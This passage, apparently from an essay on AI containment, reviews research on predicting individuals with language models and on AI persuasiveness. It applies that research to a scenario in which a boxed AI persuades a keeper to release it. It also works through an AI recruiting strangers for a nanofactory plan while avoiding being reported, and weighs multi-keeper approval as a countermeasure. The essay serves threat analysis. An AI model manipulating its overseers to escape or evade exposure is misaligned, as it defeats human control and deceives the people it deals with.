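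The model needed little material about each person. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. That left about 1,300 words per person, and a week of chat could easily contain more. They estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. This helps to explain why the method works for political opinions, which tend to go together, but wouldn't work for an isolated fact such as the name of someone's cat.

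The interviews didn't help predict how people played games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulations also chose the most profitable move more often than people do. These results are a bad sign for an AI that needs to predict a particular person's actions rather than their opinions.

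A larger test found that language models were even worse at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, studied "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person using that person's earlier answers. Those answers came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions each. *Twin-2K-500* had reported that the twins predicted people's answers 87 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

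The score was 1 for a perfect match and 0.83 for an answer one step off on a seven-point scale. The twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a model given no information about them scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Adding hundreds of each person's answers to the demographic facts therefore improved the score by only 0.002. The correlation between people and their twins was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

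Peng and colleagues gave the twins new kinds of tasks, whereas many of Park and colleagues' questions were close to what people had discussed in their interviews. That probably explains much of the difference. Better models may also explain some of it, but when Wang and colleagues tried newer models and richer information, only some of the results improved. A model given someone's opinions can predict related opinions quite well, but it is much less reliable at predicting how the person will respond to something new.

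### Predicting years ahead

Predictions of how people's lives will turn out are worse still. In 2017, researchers ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their households from survey data about the families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the best of 160 entries scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

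More computing power hasn't improved these predictions much. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports training millions of models to predict hundreds of life outcomes, again with poor results. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) also reports poor results, even with official records covering a whole population.

These failures count against any plan that depends on predicting what a particular person will be doing several years from now. They are weaker evidence about how well an AI could predict someone during a conversation, where it has to predict only a few minutes ahead and can correct itself each time the person replies.

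### What makes an AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured persuasion directly in three experiments. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who did not have the conversation.

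Tailoring the arguments to the listener made little difference. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a clear benefit from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, so the question isn't settled. An AI that had read years of someone's emails might also tailor its arguments better than one that had only their answers to a short questionnaire.

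One method in these experiments crudely approximates what an AI would do with an emulation of Dave. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a given reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. For the commercial models, the method added only 0.63 points on average.

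Choosing replies this way takes very little computing. A model of that size does about 16 billion operations for each word or piece of a word, so 12 replies of 300 words take roughly 8 × 10^13 FLOP. Even if scoring them took a thousand times as much, the total would be enough to emulate the signals between a brain's neurons for less than a tenth of a second.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. If that trend continued, gaining ten points would take about two million times as much computing. Yet two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI changed the final stages of training for the newer one. A shortage of computing power is therefore not much of a safeguard against more persuasive AI.

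### Beating the experts

Citing chaos in the brain, AI Impacts suspects that there is a fairly low limit to how well anyone can manipulate people. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have managed. A more recent study offers a milder comparison, with people who are very good at honest persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than ordinary people. Its lead over the debaters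 fell only to 4.1 points after coaching sessions in which they could study what the AI would have written. None of the 275 people who argued about politics in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing faster. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of people and AIs, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell the difference.

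The AIs in these experiments used many ordinary arguments, rather than anything like the optical illusions that Yudkowsky mentions. The researchers weren't looking for stranger methods, so the experiments don't rule them out, but the measured advantage doesn't support the idea that AI has found any.

The AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the last experiment, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, compared with a chat about another topic.

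Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This wouldn't matter if an AI only needed someone to press a button today, but an AI that needed an accomplice for several years would have to keep talking to them.

### One particular person, or anyone who agrees

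An average effect doesn't show how much control the AI has over any one listener. In the 2026 experiments, the AI shifted opinions by roughly 14 points on average, which could mean that everyone moved by 14 points, or that one person in five moved by 70 and nobody else moved. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. That is impressive for a conversation of about 14 minutes, but more than half of the opponents didn't change sides, even though they would have lost nothing by it.

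Dave would probably be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments. He has been told not to open the box and may expect the AI to try to manipulate him, whereas they had agreed to a paid chat and didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. Opening the box is also much more serious than giving away a pound.

But the AI can adjust after each of Dave's replies, like the pinball player with a camera and a magnet. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from the model's ability to respond, though a conversation also has room for many more facts.

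Yudkowsky's nanofactory plan requires less persuasion, because it doesn't matter who mixes the proteins. Suppose one person in fifty would agree, and one in a thousand would report the request to somebody who takes it seriously. An AI that approached strangers one at a time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of being exposed before somebody agreed. Persuading someone to mix the proteins is the one step of the plan that titotal considers easy, and the experiments support him. But if only one person in 5,000 would agree, the AI would be exposed first more than four times out of five. In both cases, the AI only needs to choose a request that many people would accept and few would report, which doesn't require predicting any individual.

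To persuade people, an AI also has to reach them and keep their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks may keep AIs off many platforms, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 15 minutes reading a chatbot's arguments.

A company can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to agree before anyone opens the box. If an AI had a 48 per cent chance of persuading each of five keepers, and they decided independently, it would persuade all five only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an argument that persuades Dave may also persuade his colleagues, and he can help to convince them once he agrees.
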